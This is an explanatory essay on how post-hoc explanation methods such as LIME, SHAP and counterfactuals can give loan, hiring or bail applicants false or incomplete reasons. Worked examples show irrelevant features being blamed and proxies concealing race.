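# How after-the-fact explanations of automated decisions can give people false reasons

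## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what did Lipton warn about?

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail, and they often give the people they turn down a reason. Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 a year asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model scores her application below the cut-off, and the bank writes to tell her that her income was too low. With a very simple model, somebody at the bank could read that reason off the calculation. Many models are far too complicated for this, so the bank runs a second program, which probes the model from outside and supplies the reason. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces afterwards. The explanation may be accurate or false, and the applicant cannot tell which from the letter.

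The applicant is the decision recipient, the person the bank's decision is about. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell list three things an explanation could do for her: help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what to change before she applies again. A false reason can prevent all three. She may spend a year raising her income when income was never the problem, or accept a refusal she could have challenged.

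The loan officer who uses the model instead wants an explanation that helps in judging whether to follow the score. Much of the technical work is meant for people in this position. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor compares that list with her medical knowledge. A loan applicant can't check an explanation this way, because she sees only the decision in her own case and knows neither the model nor how other people fared.

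A feature is an input to a model, such as income or postcode. A black-box model is one whose workings are hidden from the person judging it or too complex for them to follow. A bank's model can be a black box to applicants because the bank keeps it secret, and to the bank's own staff because it is too complex. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids a lender or employer to base certain decisions. A proxy is a feature that correlates with a protected attribute closely enough to substitute for it. In a segregated city, for example, postcode can be a proxy for race.

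An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Fidelity is how often an explanation's predictions match those of the model it explains. An explanation is faithful if it names what the model's output depended on. Suppose a model refuses every member of one ethnic group, nearly all of whom live in a district where hardly anyone else lives. The rule "refuse people from that district" will reproduce almost all of the model's decisions, so its fidelity is high, but it is not faithful because the model did not use the district in its calculation.

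### How the explanations work

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It works without access to the model's insides, using only inputs submitted to the model and the outputs it returns. For the loan applicant, it would work roughly as follows. The program makes many altered copies of her application, with some items removed or replaced. It submits each copy to the model and records the score, then gives more weight to the copies that more closely resemble the real application. Finally, it fits a simple linear model to the weighted results, using only a handful of features, and reports their coefficients as the reasons. The linear model is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and shown in its place.

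In symbols, where $f$ is the bank's model and $g$ the surrogate, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

while using no more than a fixed number of features. Here $x$ is the real application, $z$ an altered copy and $z'$ a simplified version of that copy, a string of ones and zeros recording which items the program kept. $D$ measures the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls away. Whoever runs the program chooses $D$, $\sigma$ and the number of features.

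Ribeiro and colleagues call a good result "locally faithful", but their formula measures fidelity near one case, meaning agreement between two sets of outputs. They also concede that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. To address this, they propose estimating how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the user that estimate.

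LIME can expose bad reasoning. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. It showed that the predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Nobody would have guessed this from the accuracy figure, which helps explain why such methods became popular.

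SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is a family of feature attributions, meaning explanations that give each feature a number for its share in an output. It takes its arithmetic from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. For any set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect on learning the applicant's values for those features and nothing else about her:

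$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr].$$

With $F$ as the set of all features, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ is added to the features already known. That change depends on which features are already known, so the formula averages it over every order in which the features could be added.

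As an invented example, suppose a model estimates the probability of repayment from income and postcode alone. Its average output is 70% over all applicants, 60% over those with this woman's income, 50% over those with her postcode, and 45% over those who share both. If income is considered first, it lowers the expected output by 10 points and postcode lowers it by another 15. If postcode is considered first, it lowers the output by 20 points and income by another 5. Averaging the two orders gives income a share of −7.5 points and postcode −17.5, which together account for the whole fall from 70% to 45%. Her postcode therefore contributed more than twice as much as her income.

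Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only this division has three desirable properties: the shares sum to the output, an absent feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. The proof covers how to divide $v$ but not how to define it. The exact averages are also hard to compute, so practical versions approximate them, often by treating the features as independent. LIME's explanations also add up feature by feature, but its usual weights come from rules of thumb and do not yield Shapley values, so the two methods can give different numbers for the same refusal.

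A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision if everything else had stayed the same, rather than dividing up the score. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refused an applicant a loan because she earned £30,000, and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so a program searches for the successful application closest to the original.

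Several counterfactuals are usually true at once. The applicant might also have got the loan with a slightly higher income and a smaller debt, and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set of counterfactuals will often help her more than the single nearest one. A true counterfactual can still leave out the fact that matters most. She could be told, correctly, that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, but not that a man earning £30,000 might also have got it.

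### The warning

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which began as a 2016 workshop paper, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. He divided the meanings into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works. A person might be able to step through the whole calculation, see what each part does, or at least understand the procedure that trained the model. Post-hoc explanation concerns what else one can learn from a model, and need not reveal how it works. Lipton acknowledged that it lets a bank, for example, keep its most accurate model and interpret it later. He also observed that post-hoc explanation is the only kind of interpretability people offer. Nobody can inspect the workings of a colleague's brain, and the process by which people decide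 may be quite separate from the process by which they explain.

Lipton counted verbal explanations among post-hoc methods. One model can make the decisions while a second learns to write sentences about them. In the 2018 magazine version of the essay, he described a system by Samantha Krening and colleagues in which one program chose moves to earn the highest reward and another turned the state of play into a verbal account of the strategy. The researchers trained the second program to reproduce explanations that human players had given. Lipton pointed out that such explanations may not describe the first program's decisions faithfully, "however plausible they appear". A sentence could perfectly match what a human player would say and still have nothing to do with why the first program chose its move.

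Lipton thought the problem was widespread. In his words, the literature "has dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they prefer. He similarly complained that nobody can say which of LIME's settings are right without a rigorous statement of what the method should achieve.

Lipton cautions against embracing post-hoc explanations blindly, "especially when optimized to placate subjective demands", because people might then, "deliberately or not", tune an algorithm to give "misleading but plausible explanations". Developers can do this without intending to deceive anyone. If they keep whichever explanations satisfy their readers, they will choose a pleasing false explanation over an unwelcome true one, and no step in the process penalises the false one.

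The original workshop paper contains this paragraph too, except that Lipton wrote there that one might "inadvertently" optimise an algorithm in this way. He changed this to "deliberately or not" in a revision that cites a web page consulted in February 2017, so the revision dates from that month or later. The change widened the warning to cover what a company might do on purpose as well as accidents of design.

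Lipton supported the point with an analogy to human conduct. He wrote that people who hire staff or select students often credit their choices to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality", and that these attributions often disguise racial or gender discrimination. He ran no experiment and cited no model whose explanation had concealed discrimination. He credited the observation about people to "several journalists and social scientists" but cited only one newspaper article, by Yascha Mounk, on whether Harvard treated Asian-American applicants unfairly.

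Tyler Ransom, Peter Arcidiacono and their colleagues later estimated from applicants' records that Asian-Americans' admission rate would have been 19% higher without the penalty they faced. The "personal rating" given to applicants was one of the main ways the penalty operated, but accounting for it removed less than half of the penalty. The estimate calls for some caution because Arcidiacono had served as an expert witness for the group that sued the university. Even so, it supports Lipton's example better than a newspaper article could.

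The essay had a forerunner, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, which Lipton published on the data-science site KDnuggets in April 2015. He mainly disputed the belief that linear models are always easy to interpret, but in one section he argued that short verbal explanations of complex models can mislead. He imagined a model that predicts diabetes and comes with a summary saying that the patient is at risk because of high sugar intake and a large body mass index, though frequent exercise helps a little. That summary might be reasonable for a model with a few features, but if the evidence were spread thinly across a million features, a sentence about the most prominent few could misrepresent what the model did. He added that a feature can carry a large weight and yet take the same value for 95% of people, in which case the weight does little to explain most decisions.

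The 2015 post describes how a summary can go wrong because it is short, even when its author is honest. The 2016 essay adds that explanations can also be skewed towards what the audience would like to hear, which is the more serious worry for someone who has just been refused a loan.

### What people say about their own reasons

Psychologists had studied the human half of Lipton's comparison for decades. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet no one mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such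 as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had chosen Tide, the students said that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people asked for their reasons often consult a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice. Part of their evidence was that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. But they admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking silly.

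Recent work suggests that it would be too strong to say people do not know their own reasons. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes and then described how they had chosen. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports that participants were often highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, although accuracy varied a good deal from person to person. A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision process and so does not discredit introspection of the process itself. Lipton's comparison requires only that people sometimes give a respectable reason in place of the real one.

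Evidence on that claim comes from the settings he mentioned. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, ran six studies of hiring and college admissions in which the candidates' sex or race influenced the choice. Participants justified their choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which made them appear unbiased to others and to themselves. A follow-up by Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that people also formed such justifications while they were still weighing the candidates, not only as excuses afterwards.

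In the hiring experiment *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* (2014), participants who had discriminated by age reported that expertise mattered a great deal to them and age only slightly. When the materials included an equal-opportunity statement, participants still discriminated but claimed to have relied even more on expertise and even less on age.

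None of this shows that software behaves the way people do. A program that generates explanations has no reputation to protect, but it can reproduce the same behavior if developers train it on human justifications or select it for how acceptable its output sounds.

### Three failures

"Disguise" is a loose word because a stated reason can mislead in several ways, each detected with different evidence. Any of the following could happen to the loan applicant.

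The feature named in an explanation may have had no effect on the decision. A bank might tell an applicant that her income was too low when the model would have refused her at any income. She could get a pay rise to £45,000, apply again and be refused for the same stated reason. A direct test is to change only the income in her application and see whether the output changes.

The explanation may also name a proxy instead of the protected attribute that the model used. For example, a model that takes race as an input may lower an applicant's score because of it, while the bank's letter cites her postcode, which may have had no effect. This case is harder to catch because postcode correlates with race, so an outsider who compares the stated reason with a thousand past decisions will find that it fits most of them. The explanation scores well on fidelity while concealing unlawful discrimination.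 To expose it, someone needs access to the model so that they can vary race and postcode separately.

In the remaining failure, the stated reason is true but incomplete. The bank has removed race from the data, the model has learned to mark down certain postcodes, and the letter cites the applicant's postcode without saying that it stands in for race. The reason is faithful, since she would have had the loan with a different postcode, and a test that changes only the postcode will confirm this. On Ransom and Arcidiacono's account, Harvard's personal rating looks more like this than like an invented reason, because the rating did count and it counted against one group. The applicant does not know that her postcode separates borrowers by race, and she cannot learn this from her own letter, however accurate, because the pattern appears only in the records of many applicants.

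## How can a method used in good faith name a feature that had no effect?

An explanation can name a feature that had no effect even when nobody means to deceive and the software works as designed. SHAP does this in a model with two features, which is small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a bank sets credit limits using two facts about each applicant. Let $x_1$ be 1 for existing customers and 0 for new ones, and let $x_2$ be 1 for renters and 0 for homeowners. Every existing customer gets a limit of £1,000. New customers get £4,000 if they own their home and nothing if they rent. The four combinations are equally common among applicants.

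| Limit in thousands of pounds | Rents ($x_2=1$) | Owns ($x_2=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customer ($x_1=1$) | 1 | 1 |
| New customer ($x_1=0$) | 0 | 4 |

An existing customer who rents applies and gets a £1,000 limit. Renting made no difference, since the model would have given her the same limit if she had owned her home. Her limit depended only on her being an existing customer.

SHAP starts from the expected outputs $v(S)$:

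$$v(\varnothing)=\tfrac{1+1+0+4}{4}=1.5,\qquad v(\{x_1\})=\tfrac{1+1}{2}=1,$$

$$v(\{x_2\})=\tfrac{1+0}{2}=0.5,\qquad v(\{x_1,x_2\})=1.$$

Averaging over the two orders gives:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{x_1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{x_1,x_2\})-v(\{x_2\})\bigr]=\tfrac12(-0.5)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0,$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{x_2\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{x_1,x_2\})-v(\{x_1\})\bigr]=\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(0)=-0.5.$$

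According to SHAP, being an existing customer contributed nothing and renting lowered her limit by £500, which is backwards. If the bank wrote to her based on these numbers, it would tell her that her limit was low because she rents. If she then bought a house and applied again, she would get the same £1,000.

The £500 comes from how renting affects new customers, and she is not one. Someone who learns only that an applicant rents should lower their estimate from £1,500 to £500, because new customers get nothing if they rent and £4,000 if they own. But once they know she is not a new customer, learning that she rents doesn't change the estimate. Her customer status lowers the estimate by £500 if it is learned first and raises it by £500 if it is learned second, so its two effects cancel.

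The arithmetic is correct, and so is the theorem Lundberg and Lee proved about it. The shares add up to −0.5, the difference between her limit and the average. The formula gives a share of zero to any feature that never changes $v$, but renting does change $v$ when it comes first.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give the general form of this example, which doesn't involve a bank. They replace the outputs 4 and 0 with $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is any nonzero number. Feature $x_1$ then always gets a share of 0, and $x_2$ gets a share of $\alpha$. The bank's model has $\alpha=-\tfrac12$, and other values of $\alpha$ can make the false share as large as one likes.

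### Relevant and irrelevant features

"Had no effect" needs a definition before anyone can count how often such cases occur. Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues, the computer scientists behind most of this evidence, take theirs from logic. A set of features $S$ is sufficient for an applicant $x$ if fixing those features at her values guarantees her output, whatever values the others take:

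$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every possible input } z \text{ with } z_S=x_S.$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise. For the bank's customer, $\{x_1\}$ is sufficient and $\{x_2\}$ is not. The pair $\{x_1,x_2\}$ is sufficient but not minimal, because it remains sufficient without $x_2$. So $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

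A feature is irrelevant only if it appears in no minimal sufficient set. Huang and Marques-Silva explain in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that such a feature also appears in no minimal set of changes that would alter the output. A counterfactual explanation that includes only necessary changes will therefore never mention an irrelevant feature.

The problem also arises with more ordinary output values than 4. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a model with three yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, which one can read as a loan model. The model uses the applicant's salary if she has a job and her savings if she doesn't, and it approves her if the one it uses is high. It refuses an employee with a low salary and large savings without using her savings. SHAP still gives her savings a share of +1/8,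 as though they had counted in her favour.

This error is fairly mild because, ignoring sign, the features that did matter get larger shares (−3/8 for her salary and −1/4 for having a job). The error is worse when an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, because a lender that reports only the main reasons may then report the wrong ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a four-feature decision tree in which changing any one of three features would alter the output for the case studied. The fourth feature is irrelevant but gets the largest share in absolute value.

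### How often this happens

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 possible yes-or-no models with four yes-or-no features. Each model has 16 possible inputs. In 99.7% of the models, an irrelevant feature got a non-zero share for at least one input. In 62%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 12%, a relevant feature got a share of zero.

These percentages overstate the risk to an individual applicant, because even one bad case out of 16 counts against a model. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of the roughly one million individual cases. Every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one in just over 1,500 cases.

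They also trained decision trees on six small public datasets with between six and ten yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 3% and 59% of possible inputs, depending on the tree, and for more than half in three of the six trees. For one input to a nine-feature tree, two of the three highest-ranked features were irrelevant, while the six lowest-ranked were all relevant. None of the datasets concerned lending or hiring, and no relevant feature in any of the trees received a share of zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also examines two decision trees that other researchers had published, and describes the rate of such errors in them as "non-negligible".

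All these figures use exact Shapley values, which the SHAP software only approximates, adding further error. Huang and Marques-Silva found that the software ranked the features in the same order as the exact calculation for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs from the same six datasets.

Five features already allow more than four billion different models. Nobody can enumerate the models much larger than that, so the researchers turned to proof. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that every kind of error they had found can occur with any number of features above two or three. Létoffé and colleagues showed that with four or more features, an irrelevant feature can have the largest share of all, and that swapping every approval for a refusal leaves the errors in place. They also found the same failures in models they built with continuous outputs, where a small change in input never causes a sudden jump.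 The proofs show that misleading cases exist at every size, but not how often a bank would end up with one.

### The case for SHAP

SHAP correctly measures how the expected output changes as someone learns the applicant's features. Anyone who knew only that the bank's customer rents would be right to lower their estimate of her limit by £1,000. This may be useful to an analyst who wants to know which facts are informative about a model's outputs. But the customer will take a "reason" to mean something her own limit depended on, and SHAP does not tell her that. SHAP's supporters have not always distinguished between what is informative about an output and what influenced it. Huang and Marques-Silva quote a promise, from earlier work on the method, that a feature with no influence on a prediction would get a contribution of zero.

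A defender could also object that many of the counterexamples are contrived, and this is partly true. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé acknowledge that they chose some of a decision tree's outputs to force the shares of its relevant features to zero.

In the bank example, the exact zero for customer status depends on such tuning, but the method would still falsely blame renting unless every applicant were an existing customer or every applicant rented. If 40% of applicants rented instead of half, customer status would get −£100 and renting −£600, so renting would still be given as the main reason. If half rented but nine in ten were existing customers, customer status would get zero again and renting would get −£100.

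The definition of irrelevance is also open to challenge, because it covers all possible inputs, including combinations that no real person has. Suppose every renter who applied was an existing customer. Renting alone would then guarantee a limit of £1,000 among real applicants, and a definition confined to them would count it as relevant. Features in real data are often correlated in this way, but the counts above treat every combination as equally likely.

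Whether a feature counts as relevant also depends on which outputs one treats as different. If the customer asks only why she did not get more than £1,000, renting is relevant and a sufficient answer, because no renter gets more. But owning a home would help her only if she were also a new customer, and she would not learn that from a letter that gave renting as the reason.

Others defend SHAP by pointing to its record. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, quote recent work that credits SHAP with contributing to discoveries in leading journals and notes that Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity does not establish rigour, and that researchers ought to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. The record is some evidence that the rankings are useful as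 leads, but a loan applicant, unlike a scientist, cannot test a lead by experiment before relying on it.

### Corrected scores and their cost

Marques-Silva and colleagues trace the failures to $v$ and not to Shapley's formula. An expected value takes in parts of the input space that have no bearing on the case, such as the new customers in the bank example. They therefore keep the formula and replace the quantity it divides:

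$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } S \text{ is sufficient,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the bank's customer, $v_a$ is 1 for $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_1,x_2\}$, and 0 for $\{x_2\}$ and the empty set. Customer status turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one in both orders, so its share is 1. Renting never does, so its share is 0, as is the share of any irrelevant feature under this rule. The idea comes from measures of voting power, which credit a voter for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

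The new score loses some information, however. Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so no share is negative, and the customer cannot tell from the number whether a feature raised or lowered her limit. She would learn that being an existing customer was enough to determine her limit, but not that a new customer who rents would have got nothing.

The corrected score is also hard to calculate exactly. A model with $m$ features has $2^m$ sets of features, and for each set a program must check whether any possible input breaks the guarantee. That check is quick for a decision tree but can be very slow for a complex model. According to the 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues, nobody has yet found a way to calculate exact corrected scores in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

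The researchers' own program, nuSHAP, takes two shortcuts. It tries many randomly chosen orders instead of all of them, and in their tests they set it to keep the error from this within 0.0015 with 98.5% probability. It also treats a set as sufficient if no input in a sample contradicts the guarantee, without checking every possible input. The first shortcut adds little error, but the second is more serious because, with many features and a modest sample, a few values can look sufficient merely because nobody else in the sample shares them. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their results are exact only for the sample and may not fully reflect the model.

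With these shortcuts, the program runs quickly on a laptop. On a standard census dataset with 14 features, it took 1.9 seconds per case, compared with 3.4 for SHAP. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 features, it took 49 seconds, compared with 281 for SHAP. It was slower than SHAP on several of the smaller datasets. It used inputs that SHAP had already drawn, so it might take longer on its own.

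The two programs often disagreed about which features mattered most. The researchers compared their top five features on a scale from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical rankings. The average was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and 0.37 on the census data, but only 0.05 on an 85-feature dataset and almost 0 on the digits. The researchers conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all their tests, but the comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Two scores that measure different things will disagree even when each is correct for what it measures, and nuSHAP's own ranking depends on the sample. The four-feature count is better evidence, because there the researchers could check relevance against every possible input.

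### How LIME goes wrong

LIME fits a straight line to the model's outputs near the applicant, so it can name the wrong feature when the model isn't linear there, as the bank example also shows.

Only four inputs are possible: the customer herself, a copy with her customer status changed, a copy with her housing changed, and a copy with both changed. Suppose each change multiplies a copy's weight by $w$, which is what LIME's usual formula does if the squared distance counts the number of changes. The best-fitting line then gives these coefficients, in thousands of pounds:

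$$\beta_{\text{existing}}=1-\frac{4w}{1+w},\qquad \beta_{\text{rents}}=-\frac{4w}{1+w}.$$

| Weight $w$ of a copy with one change | Existing customer | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | +0.64 | −0.36 |
| 0.01 | +0.96 | −0.04 |

When all copies count equally, LIME assigns renting twice as much influence as customer status. When distant copies have a weight of one third, it assigns all the influence to renting. It approaches the right answer, +1 for customer status and 0 for renting, only when distant copies count for very little. The customer cannot know which setting the bank chose.

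The line fails because housing matters only for new customers, but a straight line has a single coefficient for housing that applies to everybody. With equal weights, its prediction is wrong by £1,000 for all four inputs, and it predicts that the customer will get no credit. The measure of fit that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed would show this error if the bank checked it. A narrower setting helps here, but in a model with many features it may leave so few copies with any real weight that the coefficients become unstable.

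LIME can also err because its copies need not resemble real people. A program that alters features one by one can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of service at the same firm. The model's training data contained no such people, so its output for them may be arbitrary, but LIME still fits its line to that output. In the bank example, the whole error comes from one copy, the new customer who owns her home. Without it, the line fits the other three inputs exactly and gives +1 to customer status and 0 to renting. If no new homeowner had ever applied to this bank, the reason in the letter would depend on the model's output for a made-up applicant. SHAP runs the same risk whenever the software treats correlated features as independent, because it then also averages over impossible combinations.

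### Fidelity gaps between groups

A surrogate that fits well on average may fit some groups of people much worse than others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four standard datasets. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, which is close to a linear model, and a neural network. Neither model received the protected attribute as an input. They then fitted explanations on data not used to train the models, and tested them on people who were in neither set.

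The table gives the average difference between groups in LIME's fidelity, measured on yes-or-no predictions, in percentage points.

| What the model predicts | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 |

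The large gaps all occur with the neural network, and on only two of the four datasets. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that LIME's linear surrogates may match a logistic regression better than a neural network, as one would expect from the bank example. For the bar exam, fidelity in the worst-served racial group was 21 points below the overall average, so anyone who relied on the average would badly overestimate how well LIME explained decisions about that group. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

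An explanation method with low fidelity often gets the decision itself wrong. If LIME's line predicts approval for a woman whom the model refused, its coefficients can hardly explain the refusal. But a method with high fidelity can still name the wrong feature. SHAP's fidelity gaps were zero when it used all the features, because its shares add up to the model's output by construction. They also add up exactly in the bank example, where they attribute the decision to the wrong feature. Gaps did appear when the researchers restricted SHAP to a subset of the features, as people often do to keep an explanation short.

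The team also tested simple surrogates of a whole model. For the neural network that predicted bar exam results, fidelity in the worst-served group was 11.5 points below average with a small decision tree and 13.5 points below with a generalized additive model. The latter adds up a separate curve for each feature. Around the same time, Jessica Dai and colleagues also found, using different measures, that explanation quality can differ between groups.

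Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the practical harm by simulating a law school admissions officer who uses a model and its explanations. As the fidelity gap between men and women widened, so did the gap in how often the officer decided correctly. They calculated that among some 60,000 applicants a year, more than 200 would get the wrong decision for this reason. The estimate is speculative because they took the officer's responses to explanations from experiments on a different task. They say only studies with real users could confirm it.

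Attempts to close the gaps had mixed results. Retraining LIME to give more weight to the cases it had got wrong narrowed the gaps for the neural network on three of the four datasets, but didn't eliminate them. Giving each group equal numbers in the training data did little to narrow the gaps for the decision trees on most datasets. Making the bar-exam model fairer cut the tree's average gap in yes-or-no agreement from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in how well the tree ranked people rose from 5.8 points to 7.0.

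Part of the cause seems to be that the other features carry information about sex and race. The models never received either one, but a program could predict membership of the minority group from the remaining features better than chance in all four datasets. When the researchers cut the intensive-care data to ten features that revealed little about a patient's sex, the gaps in yes-or-no agreement for the surrogates of the whole model fell to 0.6 points or less, though the decision tree's gap on the ranking measure still reached 6.6 points.

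## How can an explanation hide race or sex behind another feature?

Even perfect fidelity does not make an explanation faithful. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved this with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that always take the same value. People accept the use of $x_1$ but regard $x_2$ as prohibited. The model $B$ uses only $x_2$, and the explanation $E$ mentions only $x_1$:

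$$B(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }x_2\ge 0,\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }x_1\ge 0,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Since the two features never differ, the two rules give the same answer for everybody. The explanation therefore has 100% fidelity, and nobody could discover from real people's cases that it names the wrong feature.

In less extreme cases, according to Lakkaraju and Bastani, a misleading explanation can still have high fidelity if the permitted features contain enough information to reconstruct the prohibited ones. Let $e$ be the share of cases in which the best simple explanation that can use any feature disagrees with the model. Let $r$ be the share in which the best model restricted to permitted features disagrees with the original model. Let $a$ be the extra error from keeping prohibited features out of a simple explanation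 of that restricted model, which should be small because the restricted model doesn't use them. Then some explanation that omits the prohibited features disagrees with the original model in at most $e+2r+a$ of cases. If $e$ is 1%, $r$ is 2% and $a$ is 1%, a bank could give an explanation that omits race and still matches at least 94% of the model's decisions.

Researchers tested explanations of a bail model using records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. The model used race and gender but not previous jail terms or missed court dates. An explanation that mentioned all four features matched 98.9% of the model's predictions for defendants held back from training. An explanation that left out race and gender matched 98.2%. Law students who saw the second explanation were much more willing to trust the model. These figures do not prove that other features stood in for race, because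 an explanation without race would also match well if race had changed few of the model's predictions. Either way, a difference of 0.7 percentage points would not alert anyone that race and gender had been left out.

The problem extends beyond bail data and beyond any one kind of explanation. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) used logic to prove that wherever a proxy exists, one can build two models that make the same decision about every real person, although only one of them uses the protected attribute.

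### A proxy that matches nine times out of ten

Real proxies are usually imperfect. Let $A$ be 1 for applicants from a minority group and 0 for everyone else, and let $Z$ be 1 for people who live in a certain district. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $Z$ matches $A$ for 90% of applicants. The bank's model refuses everyone from the minority group and ignores the district. An output of 1 means refusal, so the average output is 0.5.

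A woman from the minority group who lives in the district applies, and the model refuses her. Her output differs from the average by 0.5, and SHAP has to divide that difference between her group and her district. This requires calculating the expected output when only one of the two is known, so SHAP must fill in the other.

One version treats the features as independent and fills in the missing one from all applicants. The other respects the correlation and fills it in from applicants who share the feature already known. They differ when only the district is known. The independent version then expects an output of 0.5, and the correlation-respecting version expects 0.9, because nine in ten residents of the district belong to the group. With independent filling,

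$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.50,\qquad \phi_Z=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.$$

With correlation-respecting filling,

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.30,\qquad \phi_Z=\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.20.$$

The second version assigns two fifths of the refusal to her district, although she would have been refused at any address. For a member of the group who lives elsewhere, it assigns 0.70 to group membership and −0.20 to the district, as if living there had counted in that person's favour. If the district matched the group perfectly, each feature would get 0.25.

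Suppose the bank replaces this model with one that refuses everyone in the district and does not use the group. For the same woman, the independent version assigns 0.50 to the district and 0 to her group, while the correlation-respecting version assigns 0.30 to the district and 0.20 to her group.

The independent version correctly identifies what each model uses. But under the second model, she learns from it only that her district counted, not that nine in ten of the people refused along with her belong to one minority. The correlation-respecting version shows a connection with the group but misstates what the model uses. Under the first model, it also understates how much group membership mattered, which would help a bank that wanted to hide this.

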